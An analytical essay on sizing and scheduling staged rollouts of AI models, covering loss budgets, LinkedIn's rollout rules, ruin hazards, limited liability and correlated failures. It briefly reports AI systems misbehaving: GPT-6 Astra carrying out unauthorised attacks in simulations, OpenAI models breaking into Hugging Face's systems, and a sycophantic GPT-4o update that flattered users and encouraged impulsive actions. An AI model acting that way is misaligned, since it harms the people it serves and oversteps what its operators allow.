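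The comparison is weaker when the old model stays in use, because a dormant seed is largely protected from a bad year, while a model in service can still be attacked and can still fail. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its users still had GPT-6 Astra. On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

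## How can the size of each stage be set from a limit on losses?

A developer can calculate how many users to include in each stage from the most it is willing to lose over the whole rollout and the chance it will accept of losing more. *Balance Risk and Reward*, the published version of Li, Mao and Bojinov's paper on scheduling rollouts, shows how to do this for ordinary software. The method depends on measuring harms quickly, so it suits some AI faults much better than others.

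### A loss budget and a tolerance

The developer first sets a loss budget B, in revenue, hours of use or another measure, and a tolerance δ, the highest acceptable chance that total losses exceed B. At each stage, a random group of users gets the new version and the others keep the old one. The loss from a stage is how much worse the random group did than it would have done with the old version. Nobody can observe how that group would have done, so Li and colleagues estimate it from the users who kept the old version.

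They then divide the tolerance among the stages. Let Δ₁ be the tolerated chance of exceeding the budget in stage 1, Δ₂ the tolerated chance in stage 2 if stage 1 stayed within it, and so on. The chance of finishing all T stages within the budget is then at least

(1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂) … (1 − Δ_T)

and the developer has to keep this product at or above 1 − δ. With a 5 percent tolerance overall and an equal split over five stages, each stage gets 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1.02 percent.

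The developer can split the budget unevenly across stages and decide on the number of stages as it goes. Li and colleagues suggest holding back part of the budget for later if engineers expect to change the feature during the rollout.

### From the budget to a number of users

Suppose the developer already knows exactly how well users do on average with the old version. The new version changes this average by some amount per user. The developer's best estimate of that change is μ, and its uncertainty about the estimate has standard deviation τ. Individual results vary around the average with standard deviation σ. For a stage with m users, the total gain or loss then has

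mean = μm

variance = τ²m² + σ²m

Differences between individual users contribute σ²m to the variance. These differences partly cancel out in a large group because some users do better than average and others worse. An error in μ contributes τ²m² because it is the same for every user, so it doesn't cancel out. Doubling the number of users doubles the loss from this error, which quadruples its part of the variance.

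Let b be the budget that remains, and z the number of standard deviations that matches the stage's tolerance, which is 2.32 for 1.02 percent. The stage stays within its limit as long as

b + μm ≥ z√(τ²m² + σ²m)

The largest acceptable stage is the one where the two sides are equal. Squaring them gives a quadratic equation for m:

(z²τ² − μ²)m² + (z²σ² − 2bμ)m − b² = 0

Suppose the budget is 100 units and the developer's best guess is that the new version makes no difference, so μ is 0. If τ is 0.1 and σ is 1, the equation becomes 0.054m² + 5.38m − 10,000 = 0, and the first stage can include 384 users. If the developer were certain about the average effect, so that only individual differences mattered, the stage could include 1,860.

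The first stage then reduces the uncertainty. In the Bayesian update that Li and colleagues use, each user's result adds 1/σ² to the quantity 1/τ². After 384 users this quantity has risen from 100 to 484, so τ has fallen from 0.1 to 0.045. If the measured cost is zero, μ stays at zero, the whole budget remains, and the second stage can include 737 users. If every stage has a measured cost of zero, the rollout continues like this:

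| Stage | Users | Standard deviation of total from shared uncertainty | Standard deviation of total from individual differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 38 | 20 |
| 2 | 737 | 34 | 27 |
| 3 | 1,015 | 29 | 32 |
| 4 | 1,207 | 26 | 35 |
| 5 | 1,339 | 23 | 37 |

The size of the second stage depends heavily on the first result. If the first stage loses 40 units, which is ordinary bad luck here, the developer has 60 left and estimates that the new version loses 0.083 units per user. The second stage then shrinks to 221 users. If the first stage instead gains 40 units, the gain adds to the budget and the estimated effect per user is positive, so the second stage can include about 5,060 users.

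Li and colleagues' full method adds terms to the equation because the developer is also unsure how well the old version does, and therefore how much of the budget is already spent. The method also caps each stage at half of the available users, because an even split gives the most precise comparison, and going from half to everyone is a separate decision.

### Speed within a limit

The method includes as many users as possible without breaking the limit on losses. This differs from all three aims of expected value, log growth and low volatility. Li and colleagues point out that an empty stage always satisfies their conditions, so a developer that wanted the least variance would include nobody.

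The method can lead a developer to expand a release even when it expects the next stage to lose. After a first stage that loses 40 units, the equation sets the next stage at 221 users, although the developer expects to lose another 18 units on them. This may be worthwhile for what the developer learns. But the algorithm halts a rollout only when no group is small enough for the remaining budget, so someone has to decide separately when a version is bad enough to withdraw.

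This method adds losses instead of compounding them. Two losses of 50 use up a budget of 100, whether the business has doubled or halved in the meantime. Risk-constrained Kelly betting applies a similar limit to wealth that compounds.

Gains also count toward the total, so benefits to some users can offset harm to others. In the example, a gain of 40 units raises the loss the developer can impose on later users to 140 units. Li and colleagues also let a developer define loss in other ways, such as the worst effect on any of several business metrics. That version requires simulation and generally gives smaller stages, and they had run only preliminary tests of it.

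### How well the limit holds

Li and colleagues tested their main algorithm with a loss budget of 500 units, a 5 percent tolerance for exceeding it, and 10 stages, each with 500 newly arrived users. They ran 5,000 simulated rollouts in each of five settings. In the four settings where the average effect of the new version stayed constant, losses exceeded the budget in only 1.2 to 1.5 percent of rollouts, even when individual results were all-or-nothing or included frequent extreme values. The developer could therefore have gone somewhat faster and still met its limit. The paper describes the effect as a gain of one unit per user, but the numbers it lists for two of the settings give a loss of one unit, which fits the results better.

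In the fifth setting, the new version got worse by one unit per user at every stage, and losses exceeded the budget in 18.3 percent of rollouts. The algorithm predicts each stage from the average of earlier ones, so its predictions were always too favourable.

In another set of simulations, the new version was harmful at first and became beneficial from the sixth stage. Holding back a fifth of the budget for the later stages made the rollout faster, because more budget was left when the new version started to help. If the budget was too small, the rollout could fail to reach half of the users.

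Li and colleagues also tried an algorithm from clinical trials, which gives each person the new treatment with a probability that depends on how likely that treatment is to be better. It started too fast or stayed too cautious, depending on how they tuned it, and it did not keep to the budget. But it was not designed to follow a budget, so the comparison is weak.

They then looked at a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, simulating individual results because the real ones were private. LinkedIn's staff had chosen the stages without a budget, but their schedule roughly matched the one the method produces with a budget of 1,500, a tolerance of 1 percent, and most of the budget held back at first. A company could use the method this way to find out how much loss its past schedules implied. But the new version never did measurably worse than the old one in that release, so the match doesn't show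 how the limit works when a release goes badly.

The limit also depends on what the developer expects before the first stage. In the worked example, the developer thinks the average effect is probably within 0.1 of zero. If effects of this kind really have a standard deviation of 0.2, a first stage of 384 users has a 10 percent chance of using up the budget, ten times the chance the developer meant to accept. A developer that knew this would start with about 200 users.

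Rare, severe faults are harder to allow for. Suppose one user in 10,000 triggers a fault that causes a loss of 200 units. The first stage has a 3.8 percent chance of including such a user, and one is enough to exceed the budget. In the other 96 percent of cases, the developer sees no sign of the fault and moves on to a larger stage.

### LinkedIn's rules for each day

LinkedIn had worked on the problem earlier because its rollouts were slow and inconsistent. In 2015 its staff used more than 300 different sequences of stages, and a typical rollout had four stages of about six days each. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, proposed a framework named after speed, quality and risk. They define the risk of giving a new version to a share q of users as

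risk = size of effect × share of users who encounter the change × q

where the size of the effect is a percentage change in some metric. They never let the two shares fall below a set minimum in this formula, so a very bad change still counts as too risky when few people would see it. Whoever is responsible for a metric decides how much harm to it is tolerable in a day. An algorithm then checks the data daily and picks the largest tolerable stage from 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent of users. The rollout then stays at 50 percent for at least a week, so that staff can measure the effect properly.

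Xu and colleagues accept up to a 20 percent chance of approving a step that is too risky, but only a 1 percent chance of rejecting a safe one. If the data are still unclear after seven days, the algorithm assumes there is no effect and recommends a larger stage. LinkedIn could accept this risk because it had systems for finding bad changes quickly. A developer that feared irreversible harm should probably accept a higher chance of rejecting a safe step than of approving one that is too risky, and should not treat unclear data as evidence of safety.

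To test the algorithm, Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments. For 71 percent of them, it recommended expanding to 50 percent of users, in about half the time LinkedIn had taken. At the 5 percent stage, the algorithm approved 58 percent of the experiments after one day, and a full week of data would not have changed any of those decisions. But every experiment in the replay had spent at least a week at 50 percent, so the sample left out any that staff had stopped earlier. The test is therefore good evidence that the algorithm saves time, but weaker evidence that it catches dangerous changes.

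Xu and colleagues also show that a small, slow stage can do more harm than a large, quick one. Suppose a change lowers revenue by 1 percent among the users who get it. In their example, testing it on 50 percent of users for two days would be enough to detect the loss, but testing it on 10 percent for two weeks would not. The slow test would also lose 40 percent more revenue. A developer that minimised the number of users exposed at any moment would choose the slow test.

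SQR limits each day's risk separately, so a loss just inside the daily tolerance could continue for weeks. Li and colleagues set one budget for the whole rollout, so a steady loss makes later stages smaller. Their method is therefore closer to a limit on ruin.

A company can also stop partway through a stage. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes how a streaming company stops its canary tests, which are very small first stages, if errors increase, for example. Engineers who check the data repeatedly need statistical tests designed for that, because with ordinary tests each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

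### When users like a harmful update

Harm that nobody measures does not count against the limit on losses. For example, a GPT-4o update passed a small trial with users before OpenAI withdrew it in April 2025. The update was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please the user, including by validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's account of why the update passed the trial.

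Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety checks, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of ChatGPT users. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the update. Some of the experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It went with the users' ratings despite the experts' doubts.

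The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's measure of success was probably part of the problem. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and it also judged the trial partly by such ratings. A more sycophantic model could therefore score better in the trial. If OpenAI had set a loss budget in terms of ratings, the harm would have counted as a gain and made the next stage larger.

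SQR offers some protection against this because it counts a large change in either direction as a risk. Xu and colleagues had seen many improvements in a metric turn out to be bad. OpenAI does not say how much the ratings changed, so it is unclear whether such a rule would have stopped the update.

A slower rollout might also have helped, since OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of giving the update to everyone. But its account does not show how many users were needed for the pattern to become clear. OpenAI responded mainly by changing what it looks for, promising to add sycophancy tests and to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when trial results are good. Under a loss budget, this would amount to letting expert testers veto a release even when the measurements are favourable.

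### Late harm and changing conditions

The budget also works badly when harm takes longer to appear than a stage lasts. Suppose the new version in the worked example does no measurable harm during the rollout, but eventually causes each user a loss of 0.1 units, perhaps because people come to depend on its advice. The developer would measure no losses, complete all five stages and give the new version to 4,682 users. Their eventual losses would total about 468 units, nearly five times the budget. Longer stages would reduce this risk, but a developer that replaces its models every few months may not be able to wait long enough.

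Conditions can also change while a test is running. In LinkedIn's six-stage release, the average result for users of the old version fell from 0.375 in the third stage to 0.232 in the fourth, for reasons unrelated to the new version. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on canary releases mostly concerns ordinary software, with little formal work on releasing AI models when the data they handle are shifting.

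Such a shift can cause errors in Li and colleagues' basic algorithm because it pools each group's results from all stages. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 users get the new version before a fall like LinkedIn's, and 50 percent of another 10,000 get it afterwards. If the new version makes no difference, its users average 0.235 overall and the others 0.327, because most users of the new version arrived after the fall. The algorithm would wrongly treat the new version as harmful. If conditions had improved instead, pooling could have hidden a real fault. Comparing the two groups within each stage would avoid this problem.

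### People outside the comparison

Li and colleagues assume that each user's result does not depend on which version other users have. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a LinkedIn experiment where this was probably false. The measured benefit of a change shrank as more users got it, most likely because users were competing in the same marketplace and the change gave those who had it an advantage over those who didn't. On a social network, the benefit may grow instead, since people comment more when their friends do.

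Han and colleagues propose a test for interference between users that compares two stages of a rollout. They check whether results changed for users who had the same version in both stages, depending on how many of their friends or competitors got the new one. LinkedIn uses such tests to screen all its marketplace experiments. A developer that found interference would have reason to distrust estimates from its early stages, since an effect measured when 1 percent of users have the new version might not hold when half of them do.

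The comparison misses some effects on other people. If users of a new AI model flood a website with junk, everybody on the site, including users of the old model, may be worse off by the same amount. The measured loss is then zero. The comparison also leaves out people who use neither version, such as the staff of Hugging Face when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

### Budgets for harm from AI

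Nobody seems to have published a release schedule for a leading AI model based on such a loss budget, but later work adapts parts of the idea. An AI agent can do a lot of damage on behalf of a single user, so the number of users is only one way to measure the size of a stage. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests also limiting which tools an agent can use in a trial, how often it can use them, which data it can reach and how long it can run. It also calls for separate ways to control or compensate for actions the agent has already taken, since a rollback cannot undo them.

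For dangerous abilities, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a budget. They estimate the expected yearly harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. They subtract the harm that would happen without AI, then multiply the result by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the weights. For example, if a model would add $2 billion of expected harm a year with public access, restricted access with a factor of 0.1 would add $200 million a year.

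A limit on expected harm is different from a limit on the chance of ruin. A certain loss of $10 million and a one in 1,000 chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected value, but only the gamble could exceed a budget of $1 billion. Laws in California and New York count a risk from AI as catastrophic if it could cause $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A developer could use the $1 billion figure as its budget, but it would then need to know how likely losses of each size are, as well as their average.

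Even the average is hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues call their cyberattack numbers illustrative, including the factors for different kinds of release. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year for the world's existing losses from cybercrime, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any numerical limit.

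## Do gains and losses from AI releases compound?

Ordinary gains and losses from AI releases probably compound to some extent, but the worst losses would end the compounding at once. In the bet-hedging models, population size compounds because next year's plants grow from this year's seeds. An AI developer has no single equivalent. The closest are the revenue it reinvests, its users and their trust, its legal permission to operate, and the welfare of society. A failed release affects each differently.

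### Reinvested revenue

Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes the company's revenue as compounding in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. In Friar's account, computing power leads to better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more computing power. Parekh quotes Friar's conclusion that "The cycle compounds" in *AI*, a newsletter post.

Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* reports that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. Revenue therefore grew by $4 billion in one year and more than $14 billion in the next, rather than by a similar amount each year. But three years of figures cannot show that revenue paid for the computing power, since investors' money could have driven the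 growth in both.

Anthropic has raised far more cash from investors than its business has generated. According to its October prospectus for selling shares to the public, reviewed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, while its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion. A developer with that much cash could release a failure and still spend as much as planned on the next model. But if investors saw slower growth after the failure, they might offer less money in the next round, so some compounding could still happen.

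Weak releases seem to slow growth. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality before the third quarter of 2026. The company's revenue grew 45 percent that quarter, to $16.8 billion, which he considers disappointing. Anthropic kept its existing revenue but added to it more slowly, which is roughly what a multiplicative model would predict for a poor but not disastrous year, though seasonal changes in demand may also have contributed.

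A developer that has promised to buy computing power owes the same amount whether or not its models sell. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11 percent, so if revenue had been 11 percent lower and costs unchanged, that profit would have disappeared. Fixed costs turn a moderate fall in revenue into a much larger percentage fall in profit, and bring a developer closer to its floor.

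Faults could also compound. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that its models do a growing share of its coding and research. A model that misbehaved in this work could introduce weaknesses "into the training of future models". The prospectus describes this as a risk and does not report that it has happened, but it is one way a bad release could damage all the releases built on it.

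Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI versions of characters, never earned enough for its revenue to compound. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that popularity was expensive because every conversation added to computing costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's statement to the bankruptcy court. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, and its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate, the $150 million it raised in 2023 would last about a year and a half.

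Those losses added up month by month, but they were steady, so a developer that judged its risk by volatility alone would have found little to worry about.

### Users and trust

A user base can multiply if users recruit other users, or if their use of one model helps improve the next. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* describes the second effect, in which wider adoption brings in revenue and feedback that the company puts into research. But the number of possible users is limited. Parekh puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 900 million. Three doublings would bring that to 7.2 billion, or most of the world's population. As a developer approaches that limit, a good release can add only a few users, while a bad one can still drive away a large share.

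It is unclear how many users a bad release drives away. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and nine months later its CFO, Sarah Friar, reported that ChatGPT's daily and weekly users were still reaching record highs. The failure did not visibly shrink the user base, but more people might have joined without it.

Loss of trust may also affect customers who stay. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a dispute with the US Department of War could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. If a fixed share of customers leaves, the loss is proportional to the size of the business, while a one-off legal bill for new contracts would be closer to a fixed amount.

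The number of users is a poor measure of a developer's size if those users cost more than they pay. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026) reports that the buyer of Character.AI's platform gets its models and 21 million accounts for $24.7 million, a little over a dollar per account.

### Legal permission

A developer's permission to operate does not grow with success. One that has safely released 20 models doesn't have twice as much permission as one that has released 10, but either can lose it through a single decision. The export-control order of June 2026 took two Anthropic models offline for everybody. The government lifted its restrictions within three weeks, so the loss was sudden but not ruinous.

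A government can also withdraw permission for some customers to use a company's AI while letting others continue. Nolan recounts that in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let them use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic lost a group of customers but kept growing. A slower rollout would not have prevented this, because the dispute was over uses Anthropic refused to allow, and no release had failed.

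Companies also withhold permission to release their own models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, repeats its existing rule against deploying a model until the risks are low enough. Holding back one model costs the developer the income from that model, while the others stay in service. A ban on everything a developer makes would ruin it. Permission is therefore much better described as something with a small chance of sudden loss at each step than as something that grows and shrinks by percentages.

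### Society's welfare

Harms to separate people add up. If a fault injures twice as many people, it does about twice as much harm, and a death matters just as much after the economy has grown. OpenAI's framework accordingly uses much the same fixed thresholds for deaths and financial losses as California law.

A loss of $1 billion is less than a thousandth of a percent of what the world produces in a year, so compounding hardly matters for society as a whole. Ranking release policies by expected log growth or by expected value would give almost the same order, because expected log growth is roughly the average percentage change minus half its variance, and the variance of such small losses is close to zero. A regulator weighing many modest, unrelated harms could reasonably compare averages, as long as it also considered who suffers the harm and whether anyone compensates them.

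Larger harms could compound if they damaged what later progress depends on. Anthropic's prospectus says AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that erode trust and destabilise relations between countries. It also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Human extinction would be ruin in the full biological sense, ending the process for everyone however well earlier releases had gone.

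### Equal variance, unequal danger

Two policies can have the same mean and variance and very different chances of sudden ruin. Suppose a developer has reserves of 500 units, its results add from one release to the next, and it can choose between an even gamble and a rare disaster:

| | Even gamble | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Usual result of a release | +10 or −10, equally likely | +0.1 |
| Rare result | None | −1,000, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 |
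| Mean | 0 | Almost exactly 0 |
| Variance | 100 | 100.01 |
| Chance of ruin within 10 releases | 0 | 0.1% |
| Chance of ruin within 100 releases | 0.00004% | 1% |
| Chance of ruin within 2,500 releases | 32% | 22% |

Under the even gamble, the developer would need at least 50 losses to run out of money, while the rare disaster can ruin it on the first release. Over thousands of releases, the even gamble becomes more dangerous because ordinary losses have time to accumulate. The formula based on growth and variance describes this kind of ruin. But a developer makes only a few major releases a year, so the first hundred matter far more.

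The developer's own records would probably be misleading. Under the rare-disaster policy, the first 100 releases have a 99 percent chance of all producing exactly +0.1. In that case the measured variance is zero, compared with about 100 for the even gamble, so a manager who wanted the steadiest results would pick the policy that can suddenly destroy the company.

Reducing variance can also leave the chance of disaster unchanged. If a developer faced both risks at once, and they were independent, its variance would be about 200. Removing every ordinary gain and loss would halve the variance, but the chance of disaster at each release would still be 1 in 10,000.

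### Heavy tails

Measured variance is even less useful when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. A common model of such losses says that

P(loss > x) = x^(−α)

for any x above 1. Extreme losses are more likely when α is small, and if α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite. Any actual record of losses still has a finite variance, but that figure tends to keep rising as the record gets longer. If α is 1.5, a record of 10,000 losses typically shows nearly five times the variance of a record of 100, and its largest loss is typically more than 20 times as large. Someone who set aside reserves on the basis of the shorter record would have set aside far too little.

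There have been too few large AI disasters for anyone to estimate α for AI releases. Heavy tails are plausible because a single fault can reach millions of users or give one attacker the means to do enormous damage, but this argument is based on how AI could cause harm rather than on past losses.

Under its framework for severe risks, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, partly by testing what the model can do. It treats the abilities it finds in a test as a minimum, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule that out. For rare disasters, this is more promising than measuring variance, because it does not require a disaster to have happened. But the tests place a model in a risk tier, which does not distinguish a 1 in 100 chance of disaster from a 1 in 10,000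 chance. The company then makes what it calls a holistic judgment.

### Adding up the hazards

If one event can end the process, the useful quantity is the hazard of each step. With hazards h₁, h₂ and so on for successive steps,

chance of ruin over n steps = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

Ten steps, each with a hazard of 1 percent, together carry a 9.6 percent chance of ruin. A single step with a hazard of 5 percent is safer than all ten together, though it looks more reckless than any one of them. To match it, each of the ten steps would need a hazard of about 0.51 percent.

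Dividing a release into stages helps only if the stages together are less dangerous than a single full release. Suppose a full release has a 5 percent hazard that depends only on how many people get the model. If the developer adds users in ten equal groups, each group brings a hazard of 0.51 percent, and the total is still 5 percent, spread over a longer time.

Staging would help if the developer learned something from the early releases. If use by the first group let engineers remove 80 percent of the hazard from releasing to the remaining nine groups, the total chance of ruin would fall from 5 percent to 1.4 percent. Staging would also help if the developer stopped the release partway.

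Some risks come from the release stage itself. If every stage uses a newly modified model or gives the model access to new tools, the developer takes a new risk each time, even if the number of users stays the same, so adding stages may increase the total risk.

A developer that plans to keep releasing models indefinitely needs its hazard to fall quickly. If the first release has a hazard of 1 percent and each later release has half the hazard of the one before, the chance of ever being ruined is just under 2 percent. If the hazard instead falls to a half of 1 percent, then a third, then a quarter, the chance of ruin is about 5 percent after 100 releases and keeps rising, very slowly, towards certainty.

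In an expected-value calculation, a risk of ruin has much the same effect as slower growth. Suppose one policy grows by 4 percent at each step with no risk, and another grows by 7 percent but has a 2 percent chance of ruin each time. After 50 steps, the average result is about 7 times the starting size under the safe policy and nearly 11 times under the risky one. A developer that chose by expected value would therefore take the risk, even though almost two thirds of developers following the risky policy would have been ruined by then. The choice would look very different to anyone who could not recover from that ruin, including people with no share in the gains.

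### A failed firm with a surviving product

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 allows an American company to keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale.

Character.AI attributed its bankruptcy to several causes. Its court application cites high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Families had sued the company, alleging that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the chief executive also cited legal, regulatory and operational problems, while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* emphasises the cost of development. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*,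 reports that the company said legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business would have been unsustainable without them. The case therefore does not prove that a harmful release bankrupts its developer.

This is close to ruin for the original company and its investors, but the product is likely to survive. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's own statement, names a winning bidder, which offered more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the platform. Disney bid another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Together the bids are about 5 percent of investors' $1 billion valuation of Character.AI in 2023. The sales still need the court's approval. If they go through, adult users will keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts of users under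 18 will not transfer.

People with claims against Character.AI may fare worse. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) shows that the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. A buyer in such a sale generally doesn't take on the seller's old debts, so creditors have to be paid from the sale proceeds and whatever else the company has left. Law360 puts Character.AI's debts at more than $50 million. The early filings that Bot Mutiny read do not explain what will happen to the lawsuits.

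The bankruptcy could not undo any harm the firm's chatbots had done, and it also put children's private conversations at risk. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data, which included those conversations.

A developer can also harm the public and survive. OpenAI stayed in business after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The chance that a developer goes bankrupt is therefore a poor measure of the harm it might cause.

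### Losses beyond the owners' stake

Limited liability widens this gap. Shareholders can usually lose no more than they invested, so if a company causes more harm than it can pay for, others bear the rest.

Suppose a company worth 500 units can release a model with a 99 percent chance of earning 10 and a 1 percent chance of causing 5,000 in harm. The average result for everyone combined is 9.9 − 50, a loss of 40.1. The owners can lose at most 500, so their average result is 9.9 − 5, a gain of 4.9. Their gain would be the same if the possible harm were ten times as large, and it would rise to 9.4 if the company were worth only 50.

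Insurance could correct this if the law required it and insurers judged the risk accurately. A fair premium for the 4,500 of harm that the company could not pay would be 45, which would turn the owners' gain of 4.9 into a loss of 40.1, the same as the loss to everyone combined. Ziosi and colleagues do not count transferring risk as mitigation, because a transfer does not itself reduce harm. The premium would improve safety only by discouraging the release or giving the company a reason to make it safer. Such cover may not exist for the largest risks, as Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

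Some decision-makers have more at stake than their shares. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* over Character.AI names both the company and its two founders as defendants. Limited liability protects shareholders from a company's debts, but it does not generally protect them from claims about what they did themselves. Founders and managers may also care about their reputations, or about the people their models could hurt.

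A company can also be more cautious than society would want. Suppose a release would bring users 100 units of benefit and the company 10, with a 5 percent chance that the company loses its whole value of 500 and no risk to anyone else. On average, the owners would lose 15, but society as a whole, including the owners, would gain 85. Other developers could serve the users if the company failed, so the public has less reason than the owners to fear its bankruptcy. Rules that made every developer's results steadier would discourage releases like this one, and would do little about a company whose results are steady until it causes a disaster.

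## Are outcomes independent across users, models and stages?

Outcomes are rarely independent across the users of one AI model, because a fault in the model can affect all of them. Different models also make many of the same mistakes, and in 2026 one testing firm's error affected several developers. This makes spreading risk less effective, to a degree that depends on the correlation between outcomes, r, which is 0 when two outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together.

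### Why more users don't spread a shared risk

Suppose a developer has n deployments. The results of each have variance v, and the results of every pair have correlation r. Then

variance of the average = v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If n deployments each have outcome variance v and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their total is nv + n(n − 1)rv. The first term comes from the individual deployments and the second from the correlations between them. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, v[r + (1 − r)/n]. As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, so the variance of the average approaches rv.

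| Deployments | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v | v | v | v |
| 2 | 0.50v | 0.55v | 0.65v | 0.80v |
| 10 | 0.10v | 0.19v | 0.37v | 0.64v |
| 100 | 0.01v | 0.11v | 0.31v | 0.60v |
| 1 million | almost 0 | 0.10v | 0.30v | 0.60v |

The average outcome of ten independent deployments has a tenth of the variance of a single outcome. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.6, the average has 64 percent of the variance of a single outcome, about what the developer would get from 1.6 independent deployments. At that correlation, averaging over even a million deployments would reduce the variance less than averaging over two independent ones.

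Much weaker correlations still matter when there are many users. If the correlation between users is 0.01, the average outcome across a million users varies as much as the average across 100 independent ones. In the worked example of stage sizing, the developer's uncertainty about the new version affects all users together, which amounts to a correlation of about 0.01 and reduces the first stage from 1,860 users to 384.

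Engineers call a fault that makes many systems or users fail together a common-mode failure. Suppose ten deployments each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all ten is negligible, but the chance of losing at least one is 9.6 percent. If a single shared fault causes every failure, both chances are 1 percent. Correlation is dangerous for a developer that could survive a few failures but not ten, but it helps a developer that any single failure would ruin. The shared fault makes the variance of the average outcome ten times as high in either case, so a developer can't use that variance to determine which situation it is in.

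### Floods and droughts

Biologists similarly distinguish hazards that affect individuals separately from hazards that affect a whole generation. Starrfelt and Kokko begin with a mother who lays two eggs in a place where each nest has a 50% chance of flooding. If she lays both eggs in one nest, either both young survive or neither does. If she lays them in two nests that flood independently, she still averages one survivor, but with half the variance.

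In a large population, many mothers carry the same genes, so their flooded and dry nests balance out whether each mother builds one nest or two. If building the second nest even slightly reduces a mother's number of surviving offspring, selection will favour mothers who build one. Starrfelt and Kokko call such conditions fine-grained. In a coarse-grained environment, such as one where a drought hits every plant in the same year, the losses don't balance out and hedging is much more valuable.

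They express the variance in a large lineage's success as the variance in each individual's success multiplied by the correlation between individuals. In their example of wet and dry years, all wet-year specialists do well or badly together, so their correlation is 1. In a lineage that produces both types, the variance for each plant is almost the same, about 0.04, but the correlation drops to roughly 0.01.

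Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, let simulated organisms choose between a safe and a risky source of food. The safe one has a payoff of 1.8. The risky one pays 3.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, for an average of 2. The researchers then varied how far individuals share the same luck. For a large lineage that makes this choice once per generation, their payoffs imply the following long-run growth factors:

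| Correlation between individuals | Risky strategy | Safe strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 0.06 | 1.95 | 1.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.79 | 1.80 |
| 0.56 | 1.48 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.80 |

The two strategies do equally well at a correlation of about 0.23. Below that, the safe strategy does worse because it gives an organism protection that its lineage already has.

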